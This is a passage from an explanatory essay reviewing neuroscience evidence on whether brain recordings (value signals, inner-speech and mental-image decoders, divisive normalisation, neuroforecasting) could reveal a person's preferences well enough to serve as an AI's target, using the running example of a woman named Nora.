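At *p* = 0.682 this is about 0.1 bit, a tenth of what the person would reveal by choosing. The table applies the formula to the main results. In the last two rows, the task was to predict whether a snack's average rating across many people was above or below the median.

| What the decoder predicted | Success it expected | Actual success | Information per prediction |
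|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the nine people it could read | 72.9% | 68.2% | 0.10 bit |
| Choices of the other eight | 72.6% | 53.5% | under 0.01 bit |
| Choices of all 17 | 72.7% | 61.3% | 0.04 bit |
| Average ratings, same group of 27 | 79% | 73% | 0.16 bit |
| Average ratings, a new group of people | 79.7% | 60.3% | 0.03 bit |

The information in each prediction varied with the decoder's confidence. For the nine people it could read, the decoder was right 84.4% of the time on the fifth of choices where it was most confident, which gave nearly 0.4 bit per choice. On the fifth where it was least confident, each prediction gave about 0.01 bit. Even so, 50 predictions at 0.1 bit each provide only 5 bits, and picking out one person's complete ranking of 100 snacks from all possible rankings takes about 525.

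People's own ratings predicted their choices much better than the brain scans did. People had chosen the snack they rated higher 85% to 90% of the time, which corresponds to roughly 0.4 to 0.5 bit of information per pair. The comparison is not quite fair, because people gave the ratings after choosing and may have adjusted them to match. Smith and colleagues did not test whether adding the scans to the ratings would have improved the predictions. Few people have a reason to lie about snacks, so a better test of whether brain data is useful would involve something that people do misreport, such as how much they would give to a good cause.

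### Two goods at once

Nora's dinner combines soup, bread and company, and any outcome that an AI could bring about combines far more things. If the value of a combination were the sum of the values of its parts, a decoder could measure the parts separately. Otherwise it would have to measure the combinations themselves. Twenty items make 210 pairs and 1,540 sets of three, counting those that repeat an item.

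Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, asked whether the brain reduces a pair of goods, here a fatty milkshake and a sugary one, to a single value. For each of 24 participants, they started with an amount of the sugary shake, added some of the fatty one, and varied the sugary part until the person chose the new combination as often as the original. They repeated this to find five combinations that the person liked equally at each of three levels of preference, using 504 choices per person.

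In the scanner, responses in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the orbitofrontal cortex rose from one level to the next, but did not differ detectably among the five combinations on the same level. They were higher for a preferred combination even when it contained less of one milkshake. This pattern fits a signal for the combination's overall value, but it also fits a signal for how much better the combination was than the participant had come to expect. Seak and colleagues calculated that the two signals would correlate at about 0.93 in their experiment, too closely to tell apart.

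The result is also an average over 24 people. Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2023), in *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates*, warn that fMRI signals outside the visual system are usually too weak to be significant in one person, and advise averaging over at least 20 people. Such an average is useful for learning how brains work in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what Nora would like.

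Cross and colleagues dealt with this by collecting much more data from fewer people. Their 14 participants each completed over 900 trials on three days. They bid on single items and on pairs of items, and then, in the scanner, chose between an item or pair and a sum of money. The bids for pairs fell short of the sum of their parts. On average,

bid for the pair = $0.83 + 0.73 × (bid for the first item) + 0.73 × (bid for the second).

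People would therefore bid about $6.67, instead of $8, for a pair of items worth $4 each. The discount was larger when the two items were the same. This formula accounted for 78% of the variation in bids, though curved versions fitted better. It would be wrong for goods that are worth more together, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, but the experiment paired items at random and included few such pairs.

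To test whether the brain uses the same value signal for single items and pairs, the researchers trained a decoder on one and tested it on the other. This worked in both directions in five regions of the prefrontal cortex. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained on single items predicted the value of pairs, but the reverse test was not significant. No region responded only to the value of items or only to the value of pairs. However, each extra dollar of value changed the signal less for pairs than for single items, so the same activity could correspond to one dollar value for a mug and another for a mug with a book. A decoder would need information about whether the option was a single item or a pair to convert activity into dollars.

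Both experiments support the idea that the brain combines two goods into something like a single value. But they had only 24 and 14 participants and tested only two goods at a time, so they are a long way from showing that the brain does this for a whole way of life. Neither experiment was designed to improve on asking people what they want, and the labels in the 2025 study came from the participants' own bids.

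### Snacks beside environmental proposals

A universal target would have to cover forests and clean air as well as mugs. People value such things partly for reasons other than use. Someone may want a distant coastline to survive without planning to see it. Because there is no purchase to observe in such cases, economists use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for a proposed policy. Officials used it to estimate the damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. If the brain represents the value of different goods on a common scale, a scan might provide a check on the survey answers.

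In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) scanned 30 people as they viewed six snacks, six consumer goods, six daily activities and six environmental proposals. The researchers had explained the proposals beforehand. After the scan, participants bid for the snacks in an auction, chose between the consumer goods, and rated how pleasant the activities would be. For each proposal, they said which increases in their utility bill they would accept.

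All four kinds of goods activated much the same attention-related network, so participants were evidently not ignoring the environmental proposals. The values people later gave to snacks, consumer goods and activities correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum or both, although the statistical threshold was lenient. The researchers found no significant correlation for the environmental proposals in either region, or anywhere else in the brain, across the whole group. The proposals also produced less activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex than the snacks did, even though people said they would pay more for the proposals.

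The researchers compared the average value of each good with the average response to it in that region. The correlation was 0.88 for the snacks and 0.34 for the environmental proposals, but there were only six proposals, so the true relationship could still be fairly strong. In a more direct test, the researchers measured the gap in activity between each person's favourite and least favourite good of each kind. The gap varied significantly across the four kinds, but not when they left out the environmental proposals.

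In 12 participants, stated environmental values correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region linked to cognitive control and switching between strategies. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had picked those 12 for showing a positive correlation across the whole brain.

Khaw and colleagues suggest that different people may have valued the proposals in different ways, so that averaging hid the signals. They also suggest that the brain may have adjusted its scale to the many familiar goods in the experiment, leaving differences between proposals too small for fMRI to detect. Two seconds may also have been too short to weigh up an environmental policy. Concern for others is probably not the obstacle, since earlier experiments on charitable donations found the usual value signals. It may not matter much that the proposals were hypothetical, either. Hypothetical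 rewards can produce weaker signals, but the pleasantness ratings matched brain activity even though they had no real consequences.

Participants did, however, give much the same survey answers when the questions were repeated. Fifteen of them also bid on the proposals and chose between them. Their bids correlated with their stated values at 0.55, and their choices at 0.39. Asking people therefore produced moderately consistent information about the proposals, while the scans produced none that the researchers could use. The survey answers may still not have reflected what people would really pay, and that is when an independent reading from the brain would have been most useful.

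### Forecasting a crowd

The best evidence that brain data can add information to people's answers comes from forecasts of what large groups will choose. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* describes an early example, in which activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex of a small group correlated with how popular songs became over the next three years. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When brain beats behavior*, scanned people as they considered crowdfunding appeals. Their brain activity forecast which appeals would be funded online weeks later, but their choices and ratings did not. A second study found the same pattern.

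A small sample's choices might fail as a forecast because its members are unlike the wider public. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested this with data from two experiments, one on crowdfunding appeals and one on short videos. The experiments had 32 and 33 people in the scanner, and online samples of nearly 3,000 and about 1,000 (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroforecasting*). The researchers divided each online sample into quarters by demographic similarity to the scanned group, including age. Forecasts from the scanned group's behaviour worked when the two groups were similar and got worse as they diverged. Forecasts from activity in the nucleus accumbens remained significant in all four quarters.

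Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex did not consistently forecast the online results. The researchers propose that people first have a quick emotional response, which shows up in the accumbens, and then weigh it against their own memories and circumstances, which involves the prefrontal cortex. In their account, the emotional response carries over from one group to another because it is much the same in everyone. *When Brain Beats Behavior* had similarly concluded that only some components of individual choice generalise to crowds.

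If this is right, the forecasts work because they leave out what is particular to each person. They could help an AI guess which video most people will keep watching, but they reveal little about how Nora differs from most people, which a decoder of her preferences would need to capture. Whether someone keeps watching a video is also a poor guide to whether they are glad they watched it. The scans beat the answers of about 30 people, not those of a crowd, so anyone who can ask 3,000 people online doesn't need the forecast.

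The results also may not extend far beyond videos and appeals. Both provoke quick emotional reactions, and Genevsky told Dolan that it is still unclear whether the method works for more complex choices. Tong points out in *When Neural and Behavioral Forecasting Works* that the predictive brain region differs between studies. If researchers can look at several regions and report whichever one works, some of the successes may be due to chance. The 2025 analysis is more convincing on this point because the same region, the accumbens, was predictive in both experiments.

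Recent work on individuals has mostly turned to EEG, which is cheaper than fMRI, but the results are modest. *From metric to model*, an article from September 2026, describes a study that compared activity on the two sides of the forehead in three frequency bands and found that only one was significantly related to what people would pay. *Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation*, a pilot study from November 2026, notes that many EEG studies still predict only whether someone liked or bought a product, not how much they wanted it. It also cites a review that identifies one EEG measure as the most consistently associated with the preferences people report. Agreement with people's reports cannot show that a measure improves on them. Researchers would have to test whether the reports and EEG together predict later purchases better than the reports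 alone.

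## Decoding inner speech and mental images

A value signal can show how much Nora wants something, but not what she wants. In the snack experiments, researchers knew what each response was about only because they had chosen the pictures. Other decoders recover the content of a thought, as words or as an image. If Nora silently tells herself that she wishes her sister Ruth would come to tea, such a decoder could in principle recover that wish from her inner speech, even if no researcher had listed it as an option.

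### From a recording to a sentence

Most of these decoders work in roughly the same way. Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person listens to stories or looks at pictures. A language or image model converts each story or picture into features, lists of numbers that describe its content, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The researchers then fit a statistical link between the features and the brain activity. To decode a new recording, they use a generative model to produce candidate sentences or images and keep the one that fits the recording best.

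Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the best-known language decoder in 2023. As Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, explain, an early language model called GPT-1 proposes likely next words. The decoder predicts how the brain would respond to each version of the sentence, keeps the versions whose predictions best match the scan, and repeats. In effect, it looks for the sentence with the highest value of

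log P(recording | sentence) + log P(sentence).

The first term measures how well the sentence explains the scan. The second is the language model's estimate of how likely the sentence is, regardless of the scan.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) predicted text features from brain scans. The method starts with a meaningless placeholder and revises it 100 times. In each round, a language model replaces or adds words, and the program keeps the versions whose features are closest to those predicted from the scan.

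### How much the language model contributes

A speaker can say several words in the two seconds or so between fMRI images. The scan alone therefore can't determine every word, and the decoder fills the gaps with the language model's predictions. In an invented example, Nora thinks "I want tea with Ruth". The scan fits this sentence 20 times better than "I want tea with milk", but the language model rates the sentence about milk as 100 times more likely. The decoder will then favour milk by five to one. Its output will be fluent and plausible, but it will replace Nora's particular wish with one that an AI could have guessed without a scan.

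A language model's word predictions can even account for all of a decoder's apparent success. Suvakovic and colleagues connected fMRI data to a newer language model and tested whether the system could pick the next word of a story from 100 options. It was right 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the brain data with zeros, it was still right about 43% of the time.

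Decoders can also use clues that don't come from brain activity. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) describes a set-up in which random noise, in place of a brain recording, retrieved the correct sentence 66.3% of the time because the input's length revealed the sentence's length. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports that its decoder did better when the language model was prompted to expect a patient communicating. Such a prompt is a sensible aid for patients, but prompting the model to expect wishes might produce wishes whatever the person was thinking.

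Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, propose measuring the problem directly:

contribution of the brain data = score with the right recording − score with a recording from another trial.

A decoder that relies entirely on its language or image model would score zero on this test. A closely related test replaces the brain data with zeros, and the story decoder scored about zero on it.

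Some decoders pass such tests. Horikawa checked whether the language model had imposed the word order of the descriptions, since "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" contain the same words. The features predicted from the scans matched the original descriptions better than nearly all versions with the nouns shuffled, so the scans evidently held some information about who was doing what. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) reports controls suggesting that even EEG adds information about the particular sentence. The better studies therefore do recover some information from the brain, but fluent output is not evidence that a decoder has done so.

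### What the decoders have recovered

The 2023 decoder usually recovered the gist of what people heard. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that when a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The output keeps the topic but changes who has no licence and how far that person has got in learning to drive. In a wish, a change from "I" to "she" could reverse what an AI ought to do. The researchers could also use the decoder's output to identify which of five short stories a participant was imagining telling.

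A common measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true sentence. Matuschak considers the 2023 decoder's rate misleading because the decoder is meant to recover the gist, not the exact words. The table compares the decoder with later systems, whose tasks were different and sometimes much easier.

| What people did | Recording | People | Training data from each person | Result |
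|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listened to stories (2023) | fMRI | 3 | 16 hours | 92–94% word error, often the right gist |
| Silently spoke set sentences, 50-word vocabulary (2025) | Implanted electrodes | 3 | Up to 1 hour of inner speech, plus earlier attempted speech | 14–33% word error |
| Silently spoke set sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary (2025) | Implanted electrodes | 2 | As above | 26–54% word error |
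| Watched short videos (2025) | fMRI | 6 | Scans of other videos with captions | Right video about 50% of the time among 100 |
| Typed memorised sentences (2026) | Magnetic sensors around the head | 19 | A session of about 1 hour | 29% character error, 18% in the best person |
| Imagined pictures and concepts (2026) | fMRI | 4 | Scans of thousands of viewed pictures | Raters made the right match 78% of the time (chance 50%) |

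In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues studied people who had little or no intelligible speech because of motor neurone disease or a stroke. The participants had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements. In that area, silently saying a word produced a weaker version of the activity produced by trying to say it aloud.

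Kunz and colleagues also tried to decode inner speech that they had not told participants to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. In a test that came close to asking about preferences, the researchers told participants to think about things like their favourite food or favourite film quote. The decoder found more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish it because they did not know whether it represented what the participants had thought. They could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

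Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that Meta's typing system, Brain2Qwerty, comes closer to producing usable text without surgery. But it analyses the half-second around each keystroke, so it would detect a wish only after the person had decided to express it.

Decoders can also describe or draw what people picture in their minds. Horikawa's method described videos that participants were remembering as well as videos they were watching. In *MIRAGE*, Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images that people imagined. They showed 500 raters target images, each with two reconstructions, one from brain activity recorded for that target and one from activity recorded for a different target. Raters usually chose the reconstruction from the matching brain activity. The same image generator had produced both, so its ability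 to make realistic pictures could not explain this result.

Even a high score in such a comparison may reflect only broad categories. Suppose the targets fall into *k* equally common categories, and a decoder always detects the category but nothing finer. Zhang and colleagues show that, with many targets, its accuracy against a randomly chosen alternative will be

(1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*) × 1.

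With ten categories, that is 95%. A decoder could reach this figure by detecting that Nora is thinking about food, without being able to tell soup from curry. Kneeland and colleagues made their test harder by choosing both reconstructions from the same broad type, such as simple shapes or complex scenes.

Wishes often concern things that have never happened, and the evidence for decoding thoughts about such things is the weakest. In every study Zhang and colleagues found where researchers scored a reconstructed mental image against a target, people were recalling a picture they had seen. When participants instead imagined something from a single word, researchers had no picture to check the result against. For example, MIRAGE produced an image of a cat for "mammal", but the person may have imagined a whale.

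### Cooperation, resistance and other brains

The 2023 decoder worked only on the person whose data had trained it. Participants could also prevent it from reproducing a recorded story by naming and imagining animals, or silently telling themselves a different story, while the recording played. NIH concluded that training a decoder would require a person's active cooperation.

Decoders have since come to need less training on each individual. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) transferred decoders from one person to another by aligning their brain responses. If Nora and a volunteer watch the same film, researchers can match patterns in her brain to patterns in the volunteer's, then convert her scans into a form that the volunteer's decoder can use. *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Huth and Tang, 2025)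 extended this to people who had provided no language data of their own. For images that people are looking at, *MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024) needed only one hour of scans from a new person after training on seven others.

But shortcuts that work for seen images may fail for imagined ones. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, MindEye2 lost 26 percentage points when people imagined the pictures instead of looking at them, the largest drop of any decoder that had worked for seen pictures. MIRAGE, which used a simpler mapping from brain activity to features, lost about 6. For speech decoding, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more hours from each person helped more than adding people, at least in a dataset with 13.5 hours from each of eight participants.

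People who agree to have one kind of speech decoded can reveal more than they intended. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech with better than chance accuracy. They tested two safeguards. The first trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. The second started decoding only after the user thought of a keyword, which the system detected with 98.75% accuracy in one participant.

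An AI could still read someone who wants to be read. But part of the case for brain reading was that people conceal what they want, and a person who would lie in an interview could also disrupt the decoding by thinking about animals in the scanner. Resisting takes effort, so the person might reveal a concealed wish during a long session. Even so, scanning is least effective against concealment when the person knows what to hide and when.

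### A thought is not yet a want

Recovering the words of a thought would not show that the person wants what the words describe. "I want to be alone" might be Nora's wish, her guess about what Ruth wants, or her favourite line from a film. A content decoder and a value signal might complement each other, since the decoder could identify what the thought is about and the signal could indicate whether it attracts her. Combining them would introduce the errors of both, and it would still not show whether she endorses the attraction.

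Standing desires are as hard to detect with these decoders as with other instruments. A perfect transcript of Nora's inner speech while she works out a crossword clue may contain nothing about wanting her children to do well. A longer recording would pick up more of her standing desires, but mainly the ones that daily life brings to mind. Some may never take the form of words. Kunz and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much people think in language, and suggest that decoding inner speech may work only for activities such as counting, remembering words and explicitly verbal thought.

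A decoded wish can be no more precise than the thought it comes from, and current decoders make it less precise. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, the five most likely readings for the word "night" were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". A better decoder would remove this added imprecision, but a thought such as "I'd love some tea" would still leave out details that a universal target needs.

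### Asking questions and reading the reactions

Instead of waiting for the right thought, the AI could ask Nora about her children, the tea pickers or a future she has never considered, and read her reaction. Such questions would bring many standing desires to mind and give the decoder some context, since the AI would know what it had asked.

Decoding inner speech and mental images could add to an ordinary interview the thoughts that Nora has before she composes an answer. If asked whether she minds having tea alone, she might say no while briefly picturing Ruth at the table. The AI could then ask about Ruth, and might uncover a latent desire that no answer would have revealed. People who can't speak or type would gain even more. The AI would still have to find out, most easily by asking, whether the picture of Ruth came from longing, worry or habit.

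Brain decoding probably adds little information at present about people who are able and willing to answer questions. When participants thought about their favourite food, the decoder produced mostly gibberish, though they could have named the food in one word. People's own ratings also predicted their snack choices much better than scans did. A first reaction is not always better evidence than a considered answer. Nora might recoil from a proposal because it is unfamiliar and come to favour it after a minute's thought.

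Prompting also leaves the AI with the interviewer's problem of choosing what to ask. If outcomes differed in just 30 ways, each either present or absent, there would be 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. Asking about one per second, day and night, would take 34 years. The AI would have to ask about a small sample and generalise to the rest, as it would from spoken answers. For some questions, both the answer and the reaction may depend on how the AI phrases them.

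## Why the brain's value signals depend on the alternatives at hand

Many of the neurons that researchers have recorded respond to an option partly according to what else is on offer, or what was on offer recently. The same reading can therefore reflect different amounts of wanting on different occasions. Suppose an AI questioned Nora for months and got a clean value signal from such neurons every time. It still couldn't treat a table of the readings, with 0.5 for tea and 0.8 for a holiday, as her utility function.

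### From light to value

The senses work in a similar way. When Nora carries her cup from a dim kitchen into a sunny garden, the cup reflects far more light but looks much the same. The rods and cones in her eyes mainly signal differences from the average surrounding light, so most information about absolute intensity never reaches her brain. She rarely needs that information, because she wants to know about the cup rather than the brightness of the sun.

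Neurons need some adjustment of this kind because they can fire only so fast, while the rewards they respond to have no upper limit. *Adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* offers an everyday parallel: people can be happy with their salary until they learn that a colleague earns more. In *range adaptation*, a neuron's firing rates stretch or shrink to cover whatever values are currently possible. If the smallest possible value is zero, the simplest model is

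firing rate = lowest rate + (highest rate − lowest rate) × V / (largest possible value).

A neuron that adjusts its firing to the range of available values fires at its highest rate for a drink worth 2 when values run from 0 to 2. When they run from 0 to 10, the same drink raises the rate only a fifth as much. Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices fit this pattern (Louie and Glimcher, 2012, *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*).

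In an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, monkeys received two kinds of reward in each block of trials. Of 65 neurons that responded to reward, 40 responded differently to the same reward depending on what the other one was. If a monkey liked A best and C least, these neurons fired weakly for B in a block with A and strongly for B in a block with C. But when Padoa-Schioppa and Assad shuffled pairs of juices from trial to trial, orbitofrontal neurons responded to a juice the same way whatever the alternative was. Louie and Glimcher propose that both results occur because these neurons adapt to recent history, which is much the same for every pair when the pairs are shuffled.

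Not every neuron adapts. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* found adaptation to earlier rewards in only about 15% of the orbitofrontal neurons recorded in rats, and noted a similar share in one part of the monkey brain. Some of the other neurons may encode value on a steadier scale, but an fMRI voxel would average their signals with those of the neurons that adapt.

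### Dividing by everything on offer

Some neurons respond to the alternatives available at that very moment. A common model of this is *divisive normalisation*:

response = V / (s + sum of all values on offer).

Here V is the value of the option and s is a constant that sets how quickly the response levels off. The table uses s = 10.

| Values on offer | Option being read | Calculation | Reading |
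|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 / (10 + 10) | 0.50 |
| 20 and 10 | 20 | 20 / (10 + 30) | 0.50 |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 10 / (10 + 30) | 0.25 |
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 20 / (10 + 60) | 0.29 |

An item worth 20 beside one worth 10 gets the same reading as an item worth 10 on its own. The item worth 20 gets a lower reading when it is beside one worth 40. An AI that collected these readings over several days could therefore rank an item below another worth half as much. Within a single choice, the order is always right because the formula divides every option's value by the same number.

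Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, tested the model on neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys, each of which responds to eye movements towards one part of the visual field. The monkeys saw one, two or three targets, each worth a different amount of water. The target in the neuron's part of the field was always worth the same, but the neuron responded less to it when more water was available elsewhere. A version of the formula with one extra constant fitted the recordings better than either the target's simple share of the total value or the difference between its value and the value of the others.

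Parietal neurons also respond to attention, and a valuable target elsewhere might draw attention away. The formula may not hold throughout the brain. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that it poorly described how people learn from rewards, and notes little neural evidence for it in the brain's main valuation regions. An AI would have trouble comparing readings from different occasions under either model, but it would need to know which one applied before it could correct them.

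Asking people what they value may not avoid the problem. Khaw, Glimcher and Louie argue in *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process* that the same kind of coding explains why people's valuations shift with the rewards they have recently encountered.

Comparing values between people is even harder. If s is 10 for Nora and 40 for her sister Ruth, a reading of 0.5 for tea offered alone corresponds to a value of 10 for Nora and 40 for Ruth. Their choices would not reveal this difference. Louie and Glimcher point out that a brain with firing rates of 10, 20 and 30 spikes a second for three options would produce the same choices as one with rates of 50, 100 and 150. Ruth's neurons might therefore fire faster than Nora's even if Ruth doesn't want the tea more. An AI with one cup of tea to give would need a rule for putting the sisters on a common scale,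 such as treating each one's strongest reading as equal. Choosing that rule is a judgement about fairness and can't be settled by recording their brains.

### Relative value in human scans

Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019), in *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, looked for both kinds of value in people. In one task, 20 participants chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. In another, 21 participants chose between a likelier small sum and a less likely large one. The researchers estimated what each option was worth to each person and calculated

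relative value = value of the chosen option − value of the rejected option.

As relative value rose, activity increased in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and decreased in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Neither region's activity was significantly related to the value of the chosen option. Similarly, a decoder using dorsomedial activity could distinguish choices with high relative value from those with low relative value, but it could not detect the value of the chosen option. If a person values money in proportion to its amount, choosing $100 over $99 has the same relative value as choosing $2 over $1, so an AI could not determine from this signal alone which choice involved more money.

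The participants also chose for someone else. A decoder trained on the choices people made for themselves worked on the choices they made for the other person, and vice versa. An AI using it could mistake Nora's idea of what Ruth wants for what Nora wants. The signal may also partly reflect how hard a choice is, since people took longer when the options were close in value. However, the main brain results held after the researchers controlled for response times. Each task had about 20 people, so the failure to find a signal for the chosen option's own value is weak evidence that the brain doesn't represent it. In other experiments, described earlier, ventromedial activity followed the value of goods that people looked at one at a time.

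Prior preferences affect the readings too. Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016), in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, had 24 people rate foods, music and magazines, then choose between items from two categories, such as jazz and rock. The participants knew the two categories in advance. When two items had equal ratings, people picked the one from the category they generally preferred about 66% of the time, 15.7 percentage points more than the 50% that equal ratings would predict. They were also about a third of a second faster when they chose it. A second group of 23 people showed nearly the same bias.

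Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was already higher before the items appeared if the person strongly preferred one category. Part of a high reading for a jazz album may therefore come from a liking for jazz in general. Once the items appeared, activity in this region seemed to follow only the value of the item from the preferred category, even though both items' values influenced the choice. Further analysis suggested an explanation. The region appeared to carry both the sum of the two values and their difference, and in a scan that blends the two signals, the second item cancels out:

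(preferred + other) + (preferred − other) = 2 × preferred.

A finer instrument that measured the sum and the difference separately could recover both values. For example, a sum of 12 and a difference of 2 would mean that the items were worth 7 and 5. The information missing from the scan may therefore still be in the brain.

### Muehlhauser's argument

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI and rationality, drew a more radical conclusion from research of this kind. His LessWrong post *Do humans want things* begins with an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that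 nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The options were the same in different words, but 72% of the first group chose the certain option and only 22% of the second did. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes against a reference point, which changes with the wording of the choice. Muehlhauser connected this to Paul Glimcher's work in neuroscience. He argued that the senses discard absolute intensity and that neurons in the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex encode value relative to a reference point. People usually think they desire states of affairs, such as world peace. If the brain doesn't encode value for objective states of affairs, it is unclear in what sense people want them, or how anyone could tell an AI what kind of world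 to bring about.

Muehlhauser gave the example of a neurological disorder that a 140-volt shock would cure. A brain that could value only sensations could not value a shock of exactly 140 volts, because the nerves don't transmit information about the voltage.

Readers of the post objected that people can value things they don't sense. One pointed out that his nervous system had no connection to his bank's computers, but he knew his balance by other means and could easily care whether it was $2 or $2,000,000. In reply to another reader, Muehlhauser narrowed his claim to one mechanism, which can't encode value for objective intensities because that information never reaches it. The narrower claim is much more defensible, but it leaves open whether other parts of the brain attach value to states of the world.

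Muehlhauser's follow-up, *The humans hidden utility function maybe*, summarises a theory in which three systems contribute to choice. The first produces automatic approach and avoidance. The second repeats what has worked before, so it still favours pressing a lever that delivers cheese after someone has poisoned the cheese. The third, called model-based, predicts outcomes and can take the poison into account. Muehlhauser suggested that this third system might contain something like a utility function, but said that nobody yet knew whether it did. Yudkowsky warned against keeping only that system, because love and friendship might be in the other two.

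The claim about the senses is also too strong. Besides rods and cones, the eye has cells containing a light-sensitive pigment called melanopsin, which measure the overall level of light. According to *Light-sensitive brain pathways and aging*, they make up 1% to 2% of the human retina's ganglion cells, the cells that send signals to the brain. *Distinct Contributions of Rod, Cone, and Melanopsin Photoreceptors to Encoding Irradiance* explains that the overall level of light sets the body clock and pupil size, among other things. Sedwick (2010) reports in *Melanopsin Ganglion Cells* that, in mice, the melanopsin cells also help the brain's ordinary visual centres judge brightness accurately. The eye therefore sends the brain information about relative brightness and, separately, about the overall level of light.

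### Measuring the reference point

A relative reading still contains information about absolute value, and an AI could recover it by measuring the reference point as well. Under divisive normalisation, it could do this by reading every option on offer at once. If r is the reading for one option and R is the total of all the readings, the formula rearranges to

V = r × s / (1 − R).

For the items worth 20 and 10, the readings were 0.50 and 0.25, so R is 0.75. The first item's value is then 0.50 × 10 / 0.25 = 20, and the second's is 0.25 × 10 / 0.25 = 10.

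However, the correction magnifies errors. If noise raised the first reading from 0.50 to 0.55, the AI would estimate that item's value at 27.5 instead of 20. A more reliable method would be to show Nora the same familiar item, such as a $5 note, alongside each option. Dividing the option's reading by the note's cancels the denominator they share and gives the option's value as a multiple of the note's.

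The brain itself seems to make some correction for how its neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose one neuron adapts to offers of apple juice worth up to 2, and another to offers of grape juice worth up to 10. Each fires fastest for the best offer of its own juice. If the brain only compared firing rates, an apple offer worth 2 would look as good as a grape offer worth 10. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values did not change preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. The correction may be incomplete in risky choices, since *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex* links adaptation in these neurons to biases in weighing gains and losses.

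Muehlhauser's argument from neurons is weaker than it first appears, because relative coding makes values harder to recover but doesn't show that they are missing.

The framing experiment is a bigger problem for a utility function than normalisation is. Normalisation rescales all the options together without changing their order, but the change of wording reversed the order. An AI that measured the reference point could tell whether Nora was thinking of lives saved or lives lost. But its accurate readings under the two wordings would rank the same two programmes in opposite orders, and a utility function can contain only one of those rankings.

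### When neurons and choices disagree

The best defence of brain reading is that value neurons can reveal mistakes that behaviour doesn't show. Economists assume that people choose what they value most, but they also infer what people value from their choices, so a choice can hardly ever count as a mistake. Measuring value from neurons might avoid this circularity.

Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, tried this with two monkeys over 241 sessions, averaging nearly 600 choices per session. The monkeys chose between different amounts of a preferred juice, A, and a less preferred juice, B. Sometimes both offers appeared on the screen together, and sometimes one appeared after the other. The researchers mixed the two kinds of trial within each session, so differences in thirst could not explain the results.

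The monkeys chose less consistently when the two offers came one after the other than when both appeared together. They also leaned towards whichever offer came second, and leaned more towards juice A. Their behaviour alone could not show whether they valued a juice more when it came second or whether something had gone wrong later in the decision.

Shi and colleagues looked for the source of the monkeys' bias toward the second juice in the orbitofrontal cortex, where some neurons respond to how much of one particular juice is on offer. These neurons responded no more strongly to a juice when it came second, so the monkeys apparently did not value it more. The bias seemed to arise when the brain compared the offers.

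To study the extra preference for A, the researchers used neurons that respond to the value of whichever offer is on the screen. For each neuron, they measured how much its firing changed with each additional unit of juice:

neuronal relative value = change per unit of A / change per unit of B.

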